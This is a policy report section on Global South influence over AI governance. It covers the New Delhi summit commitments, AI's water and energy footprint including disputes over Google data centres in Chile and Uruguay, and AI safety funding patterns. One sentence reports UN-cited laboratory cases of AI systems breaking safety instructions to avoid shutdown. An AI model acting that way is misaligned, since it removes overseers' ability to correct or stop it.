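At Seoul, 16 companies made voluntary commitments about managing severe risks from their most capable models. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which 13 companies signed, cover different matters. The New Delhi signatories include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026) names four Indian developers among them: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

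Under the first commitment, companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. This is relevant to the problem Strauss and colleagues described, that outsiders rarely see records of real use. But an outside researcher with only aggregated figures still could not check how a model handled medical questions in Accra, unless a company chose to publish that.

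The second is that companies will strengthen their tests of AI systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Translating English tests is a poor way to do this. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. A health test translated from English might have no questions about it.

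It is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the usage data are due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and companies will probably report progress through the Hiroshima process, an existing voluntary reporting scheme. Carnegie India's review in April 2026 described the promises but no results, though only two months had passed. In July the UN panel noted that companies still had no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy. Without one, figures from different companies may not be comparable.

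A full set of reports in 2027 wouldn't necessarily show that the commitments had worked, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025, before the summit, of how people use their chatbots. Better evidence would be a report from a company that had never published one, or figures for countries that earlier studies didn't cover.

The language commitment will be harder still to check. A promise to "strengthen" testing sets no minimum number of languages, so one more benchmark in Hindi might satisfy it. Bhatia and colleagues want independent researchers to run their own tests. They also want companies to publish detailed results regularly and tell the communities they consulted what has improved. These seem like the right demands, because a company can meet the commitment by testing its model in Hausa and keeping a poor result private, which doesn't help anyone choose a safer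 system.

### Does a seat change the text?

The best way to test whether giving developing countries seats protects their priorities would be to compare one body before and after its membership widened. None of these bodies quite allows that, but the safety report comes close. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition drops all four as subjects, even though nearly half of the countries on its advisory panel are developing countries by the UN's list. Bias and environmental damage are on the list of African risks that Segun and colleagues drew up using the 2025 edition's categories.

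The writers narrowed the report's scope after consultation and left the wider concerns partly to the UN panel, so the advisers may have been happy with this. But their advisory seats did not keep those concerns in the report. The clearest statement of a Global South priority near the front of the report is in a foreword, where the views of people who didn't write the chapters usually appear. In it, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data.

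In 2026, the Singapore Consensus added "societal resilience", which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse, as a fourth main area of research alongside assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them. This could help countries that use AI built elsewhere, because they can prepare hospitals and banks for failures without access to the model. But the Consensus attributes the change to the growing number of incidents, so it is not evidence that new members changed the agenda.

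Comparing the safety report with the UN report is more encouraging. They came out five months apart, and Bengio had a leading role in both. The UN report has authors from many more countries and gives much more space to languages, national capacity and the supply chain. One of its examples is a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

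The panel's membership is only one possible cause, however. The UN's description of the panel's possible topics already includes the cultural and linguistic implications of AI. On the day of the appointments, before the panel had met, China's representative urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue". The Tigrinya example comes from published research, so a panel with no Ethiopian member could have used it. Governments had designed the panel to consider development, and 40 Europeans with the same instructions might have covered many of the same topics, though probably with fewer good examples.

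The language commitment is the best evidence that changing who is involved can change an agenda. Bhatia and colleagues call it the first of its kind and credit years of work by language researchers and campaigners. India attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, but companies made this commitment only when India hosted a summit and could choose the subject. Along with a wish to speak for others, India had a commercial interest, because it has its own developers who work in Indian languages. Four of them signed the commitment. A smaller country with a minority language and no AI industry might not have pushed as hard or achieved as much.

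These cases suggest that people have more influence when they choose a document's subject than when they are only included in the discussion. Hosts, chairs and the people who draft a mandate decide what a document is for, and advisers then improve it within those limits. A funder who wants African priorities in the next safety report would probably achieve more by paying for two African writers than by finding five more African reviewers.

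### Legitimacy and the focus on severe risk

In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) argue that Western governments and companies dominate the rules for AI and often set aside everyone else's priorities. A few countries make the decisions, and the rest have to adopt systems and standards designed for different conditions. They contrast this with the African Union's AI strategy, which dozens of experts from the continent helped to shape. The strategy's four categories of risk include environmental risks and threats to African values, such as the loss of indigenous knowledge, whereas the European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems by level of risk.

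The argument for broader agendas is partly moral, since people who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it. It is also about knowledge, because evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places, as the UN panel warns, and a committee drawn from those places is less likely to notice what is missing. Governments may also be more willing to act on findings they helped produce. At the UN vote, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China, called for the fair inclusion of developing countries in shaping AI governance.

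A body that most countries consider legitimate can still have little influence over the companies whose models it studies. The UN panel has the backing of 117 governments but not of the United States, which, according to the panel, has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

People who worry most about severe risk have a reasonable complaint about the New Delhi summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports the view of Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. He said that people at the summit had talked informally about child safety, national security and loss of control, more urgently than in the past, but that the official outcome left all three out. Ministers give a summit only a few days of attention, and companies are willing to make only so many promises.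 Publishing usage statistics is far easier for them than agreeing to hold back a dangerous model. A declaration that about 90 signatories can accept will also tend to avoid anything difficult. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has warned about loss of control for years, was more positive. He told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

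Brakel's complaint is a stronger argument against the summit than against broad membership. Among the subjects missing from the summit was child safety, which involves present harms as much as future ones. Investment got more attention than protection from either. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology over two years, and the event often felt like a trade fair. Excluding the Global South would not have removed the commercial pressure, which was already plain in Paris.

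The UN report is the best example of a broader body taking catastrophic risk seriously. More than half the panel's members come from developing economies, by the UN's list, and the panel describes the danger about as bluntly as the narrower bodies do. The report's summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing risk could have catastrophic outcomes, and it reports laboratory cases in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio said at the release that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. His co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, also called the risks too high.

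A broad scientific report can cover both kinds of risk by being longer. Research budgets and summit agendas are harder to expand, so the worry about dilution deserves more weight there. It is sensible to keep a narrow technical agenda such as the Singapore Consensus alongside a broad assessment from the UN, as long as governments read both. But the UN report leaves out autonomous weapons, one of the dangers to which Abungu and colleagues think the Global South is most exposed, because the General Assembly barred the UN panel from considering military AI.

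## Environmental impacts as a case study

Segun and colleagues count environmental damage among the main AI risks in Africa, but Bengio and colleagues dropped the subject from the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. This makes it a useful case for studying how researchers treat a regional priority. Environmental harm can also be measured in kilowatt-hours, litres and tonnes, which makes it easier to compare between countries than bias or a loss of autonomy. Scientists publish a great deal about it, but they study questions that matter to data centre operators much more than those that matter to nearby residents.

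### From the mine to the scrapyard

AI models run in data centres, which used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of world demand, according to figures cited in *Water–Energy–Data nexus reveals sustainability gaps and priorities for AI infrastructure* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). US data centres alone used 192 TWh.

These totals include email, video and everything else that data centres do, and AI's share is uncertain. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of 1,291 studies, gives a projection of 200 to 400 TWh a year for AI by 2030. The International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use 945 to 1,050 TWh by then, so AI would account for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the total.

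Luna Carmeno and colleagues report that emissions from using a model often exceed those from training it, in some cases by a factor of ten. A popular model answers questions for months after its training ends, and the often-quoted figures for training energy do not include this use.

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which many data centres remove by evaporating water. American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014. Their indirect consumption in 2023, much of it at the power stations that supply them, was an estimated 12 times their direct consumption. A data centre that switches to a cooling system that needs more electricity can therefore reduce its own water use but increase water use at a power station elsewhere.

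Making the hardware also harms the environment. Chip factories use millions of litres of water a day and release toxic by-products, and mining for lithium, cobalt and rare earths depletes and pollutes water. In many of the studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, hardware and buildings account for 30% to 50% of AI's lifetime carbon emissions, although these estimates are uncertain.

Old equipment becomes electronic waste. The world produced 62 million tonnes of it in 2022, and the UN's monitoring report projects 82 million for 2030. Most of this is ordinary electronics such as phones and appliances, so the total is a poor measure of AI's effect. Some countries appear badly prepared for more waste. Segun and colleagues found national policies on electronic waste in only 11 African countries. Millions of Africans work in informal recycling, where the waste can make them ill.

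*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi et al., 2026) reports that Africa, the Middle East and Latin America together receive less than 4% of the world's new data-centre capacity. For many poor countries, the environmental effects of mining and hardware disposal probably matter more than those of data centres. The Democratic Republic of Congo, for example, mines most of the world's cobalt but has hardly any data centres.

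### One cluster's electricity and water

Syed and colleagues modelled a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small by the standards of the large AI companies. Each server holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and evaporative cooling in a very hot place takes about 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The rest is multiplication:

Power: 128 servers × 10.2 kW = 1,306 kW

Electricity in a year: 1,306 kW × 8,760 hours = 11.4 million kWh

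Water in a year: 11.4 million kWh × 3 litres per kWh = 34.3 million litres

At 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, the low end of the range for hot climates, the total is 20.6 million litres. Syed and colleagues call their power estimates conservative, but the calculation assumes that every server runs at its peak all year, which real clusters rarely do.

The 11.4 million kilowatt-hours cover only the computers. Cooling, lighting and other equipment add to the bill, and engineers express the total as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity that the whole building uses divided by the electricity that the computers use. At a PUE of 1.8, typical of ordinary business data centres in hot places, the cluster needs 20.6 million kilowatt-hours a year. Multiplying that by the carbon intensity of each country's grid gives the emissions:

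| Country | Water with evaporative cooling, million litres a year | CO2, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 34.3 | 9,624 |
| Bangladesh | 32.0 | 14,330 |
| India | 22.9 | 13,795 |
| Kenya | 13.7 | 1,964 |

Kenya does well because its electricity is mostly renewable and its climate is milder. The same computing would emit 412 tonnes in Sweden, 35 times less than in Bangladesh.

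Comparisons with household use can make the water figures look frightening or trivial. Syed and colleagues quote an estimate that a one-megawatt data centre uses 25.5 million litres a year, "enough for the daily needs of 300,000 people". This compares a year of cooling with one day of household use. The same water would supply about 820 people for a year. For their own cluster in the Emirates, they use the fairer full-year comparison and get 940 people.

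The model cluster uses little water for a city, but water use grows in proportion to power. The planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi could reach 5 gigawatts, about 2,100 times the power of the model cluster. Cooling all of it by evaporation would take around 73 billion litres of water a year, more than all American data centres combined used directly in 2023. The operators have good reason to avoid this, since immersion cooling, in which the servers sit in a bath of fluid, cuts the model cluster's water use by 98%.

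Some published totals for data-centre water use are implausible. Syed and colleagues report that India's 271 data centres consumed about 150 billion litres in 2024. Their model implies about 2 litres per kilowatt-hour in India, so the data centres would have used 75 TWh of electricity, or 18% of the total for all the world's data centres. India's share of the industry is far smaller than that, so the water figure must either include water used at power stations or be far too high.

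The comparison with Sweden is relevant to whether countries should own their computing power. Syed and colleagues argue that no country can simultaneously have full control of its AI, a small environmental footprint, and cheap water and power for its citizens. Their cases suggest that this conflict is much sharper in some places than in others. Kenya can run a modest cluster with low emissions, while Bangladesh would have to run its own on a dirty and unreliable grid. They recommend small models for countries short of water and power, and their argument for this is sound even if the conflict is less strict than they claim.

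### Disputes in Chile and Uruguay

Luna Carmeno and colleagues note that data centres are often located where water is already scarce, and that they compete with residents for it. Two of the best-known conflicts involve Google in South America.

Google planned a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Its environmental filing allowed for 169 litres of water a second, or about 5.3 billion litres a year if drawn constantly. Central Chile had been in drought for about a decade. Residents found the figure in the filing and campaigned against the project, but the authorities approved it in 2020. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the assessment had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer under the city. That September, Google said it would restart the application with an air-cooled design.

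Uruguay's dispute began when the government kept confidential how much water Google's planned data centre in Canelones, near Montevideo, would use. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, went to court to get the information. The environment ministry's figures put the demand at 7.6 million litres a day, about as much as 55,000 people use at home. The figures became public during the 2023 drought, when Montevideo's tap water had turned salty. Google switched to a smaller, air-cooled design and began building in 2024.

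Both campaigns got most of what they wanted on water. Air cooling usually uses more electricity than water cooling, but that matters less in Uruguay, where nearly all power is renewable, than it would in Bangladesh. Neither project was specifically for AI, and the Chilean one predates ChatGPT by several years, but they are still a good guide to what happens when a large data centre arrives in a dry place, because the effect on an aquifer doesn't depend on what the computers are used for.

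Residents, a university researcher and judges changed these plans. They needed to know how much water the company would take and whether the local supply could support that use. Companies can easily calculate the first, but the second requires a local study.

### What researchers measure

Huang and colleagues used language models to sort 12,825 studies of water or energy use in four activities that AI depends on: mining, chip-making, data centres and electronic waste. Among 856 studies of water and data centres, only 15 looked at pressure on nearby water supplies. Only 21 measured the water used to generate a data centre's electricity, although in the United States this indirect use is many times larger than direct use.

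| What the studies of data centres measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Energy studies that measure direct energy use | 70.6% |
| Water studies that measure direct water use | 24.5% |
| Water studies that measure water used to produce energy | 2.5% |
| Water studies that assess nearby water supplies | 1.8% |
| Energy studies that assess nearby energy supplies | 1.4% |

Researchers measure energy much more often than water, perhaps because operators pay for electricity and want to use less of it. They study effects on people least. Across all four activities, about 1% of the water studies and 1.6% of the energy studies covered how the industry affects communities or how communities affect it. Only two studies in the collection assessed social impacts in distant places, and both were about mining.

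The total of 12,825 papers overstates how much work there is on AI. The collection includes papers dating back to 1981, so many must be about mining or chip factories in general. The shares for data centres are more informative.

Luna Carmeno and colleagues read their studies in more detail and found a similar imbalance. Of 523 studies on AI and the environment, 72% dealt with energy or carbon dioxide and fewer than 5% with water. Most were about using AI to help the environment, for example by running an electricity grid more efficiently, and 92% of these were positive. This is less encouraging than it sounds, because researchers who build a tool to save energy usually report that it does. Only 53% of the studies of wider effects were positive. Many of these considered rebound, where people use more of a service because it has become cheaper or more efficient.

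Neither half of the review adequately covers the concerns that people in poorer countries raise most often. Another 768 studies covered human well-being, but only about eight of them (1%) looked at the effects of producing and running AI systems. That category includes badly paid data work and the effects on mining communities and people living near data centres. The review stopped at the end of 2024 and covered only work in English, so it would have missed a Chilean thesis in Spanish on the Cerrillos aquifer.

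### Attention within AI ethics and safety

Work on AI ethics has mentioned the environment for years without examining it much. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found sustainability in 14 and transparency in 73. Some of the 14 were about using AI to protect nature, so fewer than 14 dealt with AI's own environmental footprint.

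The 33 papers Silva found on environmental and societal impact make up 0.8% of the ethics papers, and some may not be about the environment. Huang and colleagues' 856 studies of water and data centres outnumber them by 26 to 1. The two collections cover different years and kinds of publication, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the research on the subject is done outside AI ethics. Silva's count probably also misses research on making models more efficient, which saves energy but would usually be classed as general machine learning.

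The number of safety papers that consider the environment is unknown because Silva's scheme for safety has no such topic, but there are probably not many. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions energy, but as a possible bottleneck on AI's progress. The UN panel at least treats environmental impacts as an open question.

### Where the work is done

Nobody seems to have published a count, by location, of researchers who study AI's environmental footprint. Three sources come close, but each measures something else.

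Huang and colleagues recorded which countries studies were about, so a Chilean hydrologist's study of data centres in Virginia would count towards the American total. Only 1,863 of their 12,825 studies (14.5%) named a country in the title or abstract, and these were mostly about the United States, China, Europe and a few countries in East and South Asia.

*Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, by Capolini, Goglia and colleagues, counts 490 papers on AI and the environment from 2004 to 2024. It concludes that Africa and South America are under-represented, based partly on which countries' papers have the most citations. Its ranking of institutions by number of papers looks quite different, with De La Salle University in the Philippines first at eleven and Indian, Iranian and Saudi universities close behind. These counts are too small to show much about whole countries. The 490 papers also mix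 studies of AI's environmental footprint with studies that use AI to monitor land or reduce waste.

*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), which covers the use of AI in sustainability science, gives a larger count. The United States has 2,548 entries and China 2,286. Brazil has 386, more than Canada or Spain. Brazil is outside the top ten for AI safety articles, so it may start from a much stronger position in environmental science. However, the count combines the countries that papers discuss with the countries where their authors work, and foreign scientists write a lot about the Amazon.

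Researchers could easily do a proper count by taking the studies in Huang and colleagues' collection that measure a data centre's energy or water use and looking up the authors' institutions. Until someone does, there is good evidence that some places are neglected but only weak evidence about which researchers neglect them.

### Who calls it a safety issue

Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, takes a similar position to Segun and colleagues. In February 2026 he spoke at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), he said that safety must cover harms to water and the environment, and called for "full lifecycle accountability", from the mine to the finished model.

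The network's founders chose five main projects to work on first, covering tests in many languages, harms to women, government purchasing, evaluation methods and AI in health care. None is about the environment. These are sensible choices for organisations that specialise in technology policy, but they suggest that environmental impacts can be left out even when people from the Global South set the agenda.

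Governments have not pressed the issue much either. Syed and colleagues say that the AI strategies of Bangladesh, the United Arab Emirates and most African Union members contain little or no analysis of water supply, grid capacity or emissions. Bangladesh's policy calls for buying AI chips centrally but doesn't consider where to put them, although more than a fifth of the country floods in an average year. Many of these governments want data centres for the investment and independence they bring, but the gain in jobs can be small. An American development agency invested $300 million in an African data-centre company, which created 31 megawatts of capacity and about 100 direct jobs.

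Campaigners have given the subject more attention. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil society groups, issued a statement for the UN's talks on AI governance in July 2026. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) summarises their argument that communities in the South supply the minerals, land, energy and water for AI without a say in how it develops. The coalitions want governments to apply a principle from climate treaties, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but those that caused more of the damage and can afford more must do more.

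The summary describes these impacts as extraction and injustice and never uses the word "safety". This may be deliberate, since calling them a safety problem would suggest that experts should reduce a risk, not that someone should give up power or pay. The coalitions also want public investment in computing power, which would itself need electricity and water. They could answer that a public data centre would at least be accountable to people nearby.

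Brazil came closest to making the environment part of an AI safety institute's work. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it announced plans for an institute focused on environmental applications. The phrase suggests using AI to monitor forests or predict floods rather than measuring what AI itself consumes. More than a year later, no Latin American government had a working AI safety institute, and Brazil's main AI bill does not create one. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" that would advise the government without regulating companies, but the proposal has no legal mandate or budget.

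### Small shares and local harm

One argument for leaving the environment out of AI safety is that AI's share of the damage is small. Segun and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund projection that AI could add about 1.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2025 and 2030. That is roughly 280 million tonnes a year, less than 1% of the roughly 37 billion tonnes the world emits annually from fossil fuels. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite a projection that AI could account for 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water withdrawals in 2027, under 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres the world withdraws each year.

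AI's small share of global emissions is a strong argument when the concern is carbon, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Segun and colleagues are right that Africa suffers disproportionately from climate change, but eliminating AI's emissions would barely reduce African droughts. AI's share could grow, and it is worth monitoring because the sector expects to double its electricity use in six years.

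The argument is much weaker for water. Saving a litre in Finland does not help Santiago, and a data centre that uses a negligible share of the world's water can still take too much from one aquifer. It is more useful to compare a data centre's water use with the local supply, but studies seldom do this. Pollution from a mine or a scrapyard is also a local problem.

A second objection is that environmental research already has its own experts and funders. A hydrologist is better qualified to assess an aquifer than someone who studies deception in language models, and in Chile and Uruguay, existing environmental laws and agencies mattered most. If AI safety organisations also worked on water use, they might do it badly and have less time for problems that nobody else works on. This objection seems right for decisions about individual sites. A country that wants to protect its rivers from data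 centres should probably strengthen its environment ministry before founding an AI institute.

Environmental scientists still need some help from the AI industry. Luna Carmeno and colleagues cite an analysis that found 84% of the use of leading language models involved models with no environmental disclosure. A ministry can ask how much water a building will need, but can't work out from a permit application how much energy a particular model uses per question or how fast demand will grow. AI safety institutes already negotiate with companies for access to models. With little extra effort, they could also ask for energy and water figures and pass them to people who can use them. Studies of mining towns and aquifers would need much more money, and whether any of it could come from AI safety grants depends on how each funder defines the field.

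## Grant records and what funders ask for

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few donors whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe. Development agencies and other foundations fund most of the work on health, jobs, languages and rights in poorer countries. A researcher in Nairobi who wants to study mining towns or hospital chatbots has to persuade one of these groups, and both have firm ideas about what they want to fund.

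### The main AI safety funders

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they were likely to give in 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Way in for a new applicant, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
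| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | No open call |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Application form |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Application form |
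| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | No open application |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | No open call |
| Four smaller funders, including Manifund | $7M | $33M | Application forms |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million, about 72% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The $409 million combines two funds, one for advanced AI ($324 million) and one for global catastrophic risks ($85 million), and excludes grants that Coefficient hasn't published. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) defines the category differently and reports $351 million for technical safety, security and building up the field, about twice the $168 million of 2024.

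The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round. Its main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is paying $29.03 million, or 46% of the round. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons. An applicant can therefore approach three organisations with different evaluators and still depend on the same two donors.

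Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, is the only large funder in the table with a stated focus on Asia, including China. It also works in Europe and doesn't publish how much money goes to each region. One of its named grantees, the Singapore AI Safety Hub, is in a country the World Bank classifies as high-income. We therefore can't count Astralis's $100 million as funding for the Global South.

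### Latin America's share

One informal estimate puts Coefficient's grants for AI safety capacity in Latin America at roughly $800,000. Set against its giving in 2025, that is:

$800,000 / $409,000,000 = 0.2%

This ratio is only a rough guide, because the $800,000 covers a handful of grants made over several years, while the $409 million covers only 2025. If the grants were spread over four years, the average would be $200,000 a year, or 0.05% of the 2025 figure. Coefficient gave less in earlier years, so the true share probably lies between 0.05% and the original ratio. Nearly half of the $800,000 may be a single grant. A list from Open Philanthropy shows $390,155 for a now-closed fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City.

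The estimate also undercounts support for Latin Americans because it covers only programmes in the region. It excludes, for example, a Brazilian who wins a place on a Coefficient-funded fellowship in London. It could also miss small grants that reach Latin Americans through intermediaries such as BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient supports.

These errors would have to be very large to explain the gap between Latin America and the Caribbean's share of AI papers and its share of Coefficient's funding. The region produces 1.9% of the AI papers with a known country. The same share of Coefficient's 2025 giving would be $7.8 million, nearly ten times the estimate of what the region has received in all years combined.

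The national science councils of Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. Larger sums in the region have gone to projects such as LatamGPT, an open language model trained on Latin American text and backed by the development bank CAF and Amazon's cloud business. Its main purposes are regional representation and independence from foreign models.

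### Money for development, languages and ethics

The largest programme of this kind with published figures is AI4D, which funds the African hub on AI safety. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) started it in 2020 with Sweden's aid agency, as a five-year, CAD20 million programme for Africa. It funded three policy research hubs, three laboratories at public universities and nearly 100 local projects. Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, joined for a second phase, and an expansion into Asia brought the total to CAD100 million, according to IDRC.

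| Programme | Published amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI4D | CAD100M in total | Responsible AI in Africa and Asia |
| McGovern Foundation | over $75M in 2025 | 149 grants in 13 countries |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations | over $18M in one set of grants | AI "for the public good" |
| AI for Global Health | CAD15.5M | Health research in the Global South |
| AI Evidence Alliance | over CAD5M | Finding out which AI tools work, and for whom |
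| Gates Foundation call | up to $3M | Language-model projects led from poorer countries |
| Mozilla's Africa Mradi | over $60,000 | Seven studies of AI's effects in Africa |

The amounts come from Devex's *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025), the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, The Global Health Network, IDRC, the Gates Foundation and Mozilla (2024). They can't be added up because some cover one funding call and others cover several years. Much of the money also funds uses of AI rather than research on its risks. The McGovern grants, for instance, fund farming advice and forecasts for medical aid.

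AI4D is small next to the catastrophic-risk funders. FCDO's *AI for Development* (2025) values the programme's 2024 to 2029 phase at £63.6 million, including IDRC's contribution. That averages £12.7 million a year, or roughly $17 million at recent exchange rates, which is about 4% of what Coefficient gave in 2025. But AI4D directs nearly all of its effort at low- and middle-income countries, so it may well be the bigger source of funding for an African researcher.

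Computing power gets even less funding. IDRC announced CAD1.5 million for it as part of Canada's G7 commitments. High-end AI chips have typically cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000 each, so this would buy a few dozen.

Coefficient Giving has also moved partly towards these subjects, offering $10 million to $30 million in 2026 for work on how advanced AI could affect health and incomes, especially among the global poor. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient suggests studying what happens to a country's tax revenue if AI replaces its call-centre workers, and describes work focused on poorer countries as "relatively neglected". Research on poverty from lost jobs, the first danger Abungu and colleagues describe, would fit this request well.

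Coefficient keeps this programme separate from its fund for catastrophic AI risks. A grant to study job losses in the Philippines would therefore count as global health and wouldn't appear in the $409 million or its equivalent for 2026. Some of the apparent neglect in the AI safety figures reflects which budget a grant comes from. However, the programme's $30 million is still only 3% of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to give for catastrophic risks in the same year.

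### How a grant changes the question

Consider a hypothetical team at a university in Recife, in Brazil, that wants to know whether hospital chatbots give dangerous advice in Portuguese.

A funder first sets the scope of a call. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million to people founding AI safety organisations. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it automatically filters out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI". That filter would probably exclude the hospital study. The team could instead propose to test whether models refuse requests in Portuguese for help with a biological weapon. That would be useful, but the hospital would learn nothing about its chatbot. The funder would have changed the team's question without rejecting a proposal, and no grant database would show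 the change.

Tailwind also filters out proposals that its systems identify as AI-generated. This is understandable, since anyone can now use AI to produce many applications quickly, but the filter may also exclude people who used a chatbot to improve their English.

The team then has to find a funder that will read its proposal. The funders in the table with a general application form expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Another 38% comes from funders with no open call or form. The remaining 54% comes from Coefficient. It has some open calls, and its field-building team accepts general applications, but Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research.

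Grantmakers who look for projects themselves can act fast. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Grantmakers can notice a Fields medallist without an application, but a team in Recife has to apply unless a grantmaker already knows its work. People in Berkeley or London have many more chances to meet grantmakers. Coefficient's call for AI governance projects accepted applicants from any country, but it closed in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps themselves.

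Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for that governance work also preferred first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, leaders with a record of good research, and established institutions. It advised smaller projects to try other funders first. Mozilla's seven African projects got about $9,000 each, so even a successful one would have needed to grow more than twentyfold to reach Coefficient's usual minimum.

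Few funders cover the range in between, and they change quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. BlueDot has taken over part of this role. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, and it offers up to $200,000 to people changing careers or starting projects.

Rules on foreign recipients add delays. A group without charitable status under American law needs extra checks, and its own country may restrict foreign money. Coefficient Giving usually recommends grants to intermediaries, such as donor-advised funds, instead of paying the grants itself. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* for institutions says that it often can't guarantee payment while checks are under way.

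The Survival and Flourishing Fund can support charities in any country except those "considered adversarial to the US". It works mainly with companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and may impose stricter conditions on companies elsewhere. Individual researchers need a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf. A few programmes exclude the Global South outright. The data company Mercor's $5 million safety fund accepts only applicants in the United States or Britain, and AI Forge, an American government programme, funds only American universities.

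Payment terms can matter as much as eligibility. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its Alignment Project to researchers worldwide but normally pays monthly in arrears, with an advance only in exceptional cases. A rich university can pay salaries while it waits, but a small charity in Accra may have to turn the grant down or join a larger partner abroad, which would then have a say in what the charity studies.

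A grantee that depends on one donor has reason to keep its work within that donor's interests and is vulnerable if the money stops. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, programmes that had relied on its founder's giving cancelled outreach in Latin America. Foreign funding can also cause a political problem, since local universities may not want to look like branches of an American philanthropy.

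### Development funders have their own agendas

The hospital team might do better with a development funder, but it would face restrictions there too. The Gates Foundation's call required projects to be led by investigators in low- and middle-income countries and to apply a model such as GPT-4 to one of the UN's development goals. Local researchers lead the work, but they are expected to build an application, so a study that concluded hospitals shouldn't use the chatbot would not fit the call easily.

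A 2025 call from IDRC and the FCDO, listed by fundsforNGOs, asked for research on how AI affects jobs, productivity and inequality in Africa. Those subjects are close to African researchers' stated priorities. The funders may have listened to researchers, or researchers may have adapted their priorities to the available funding.

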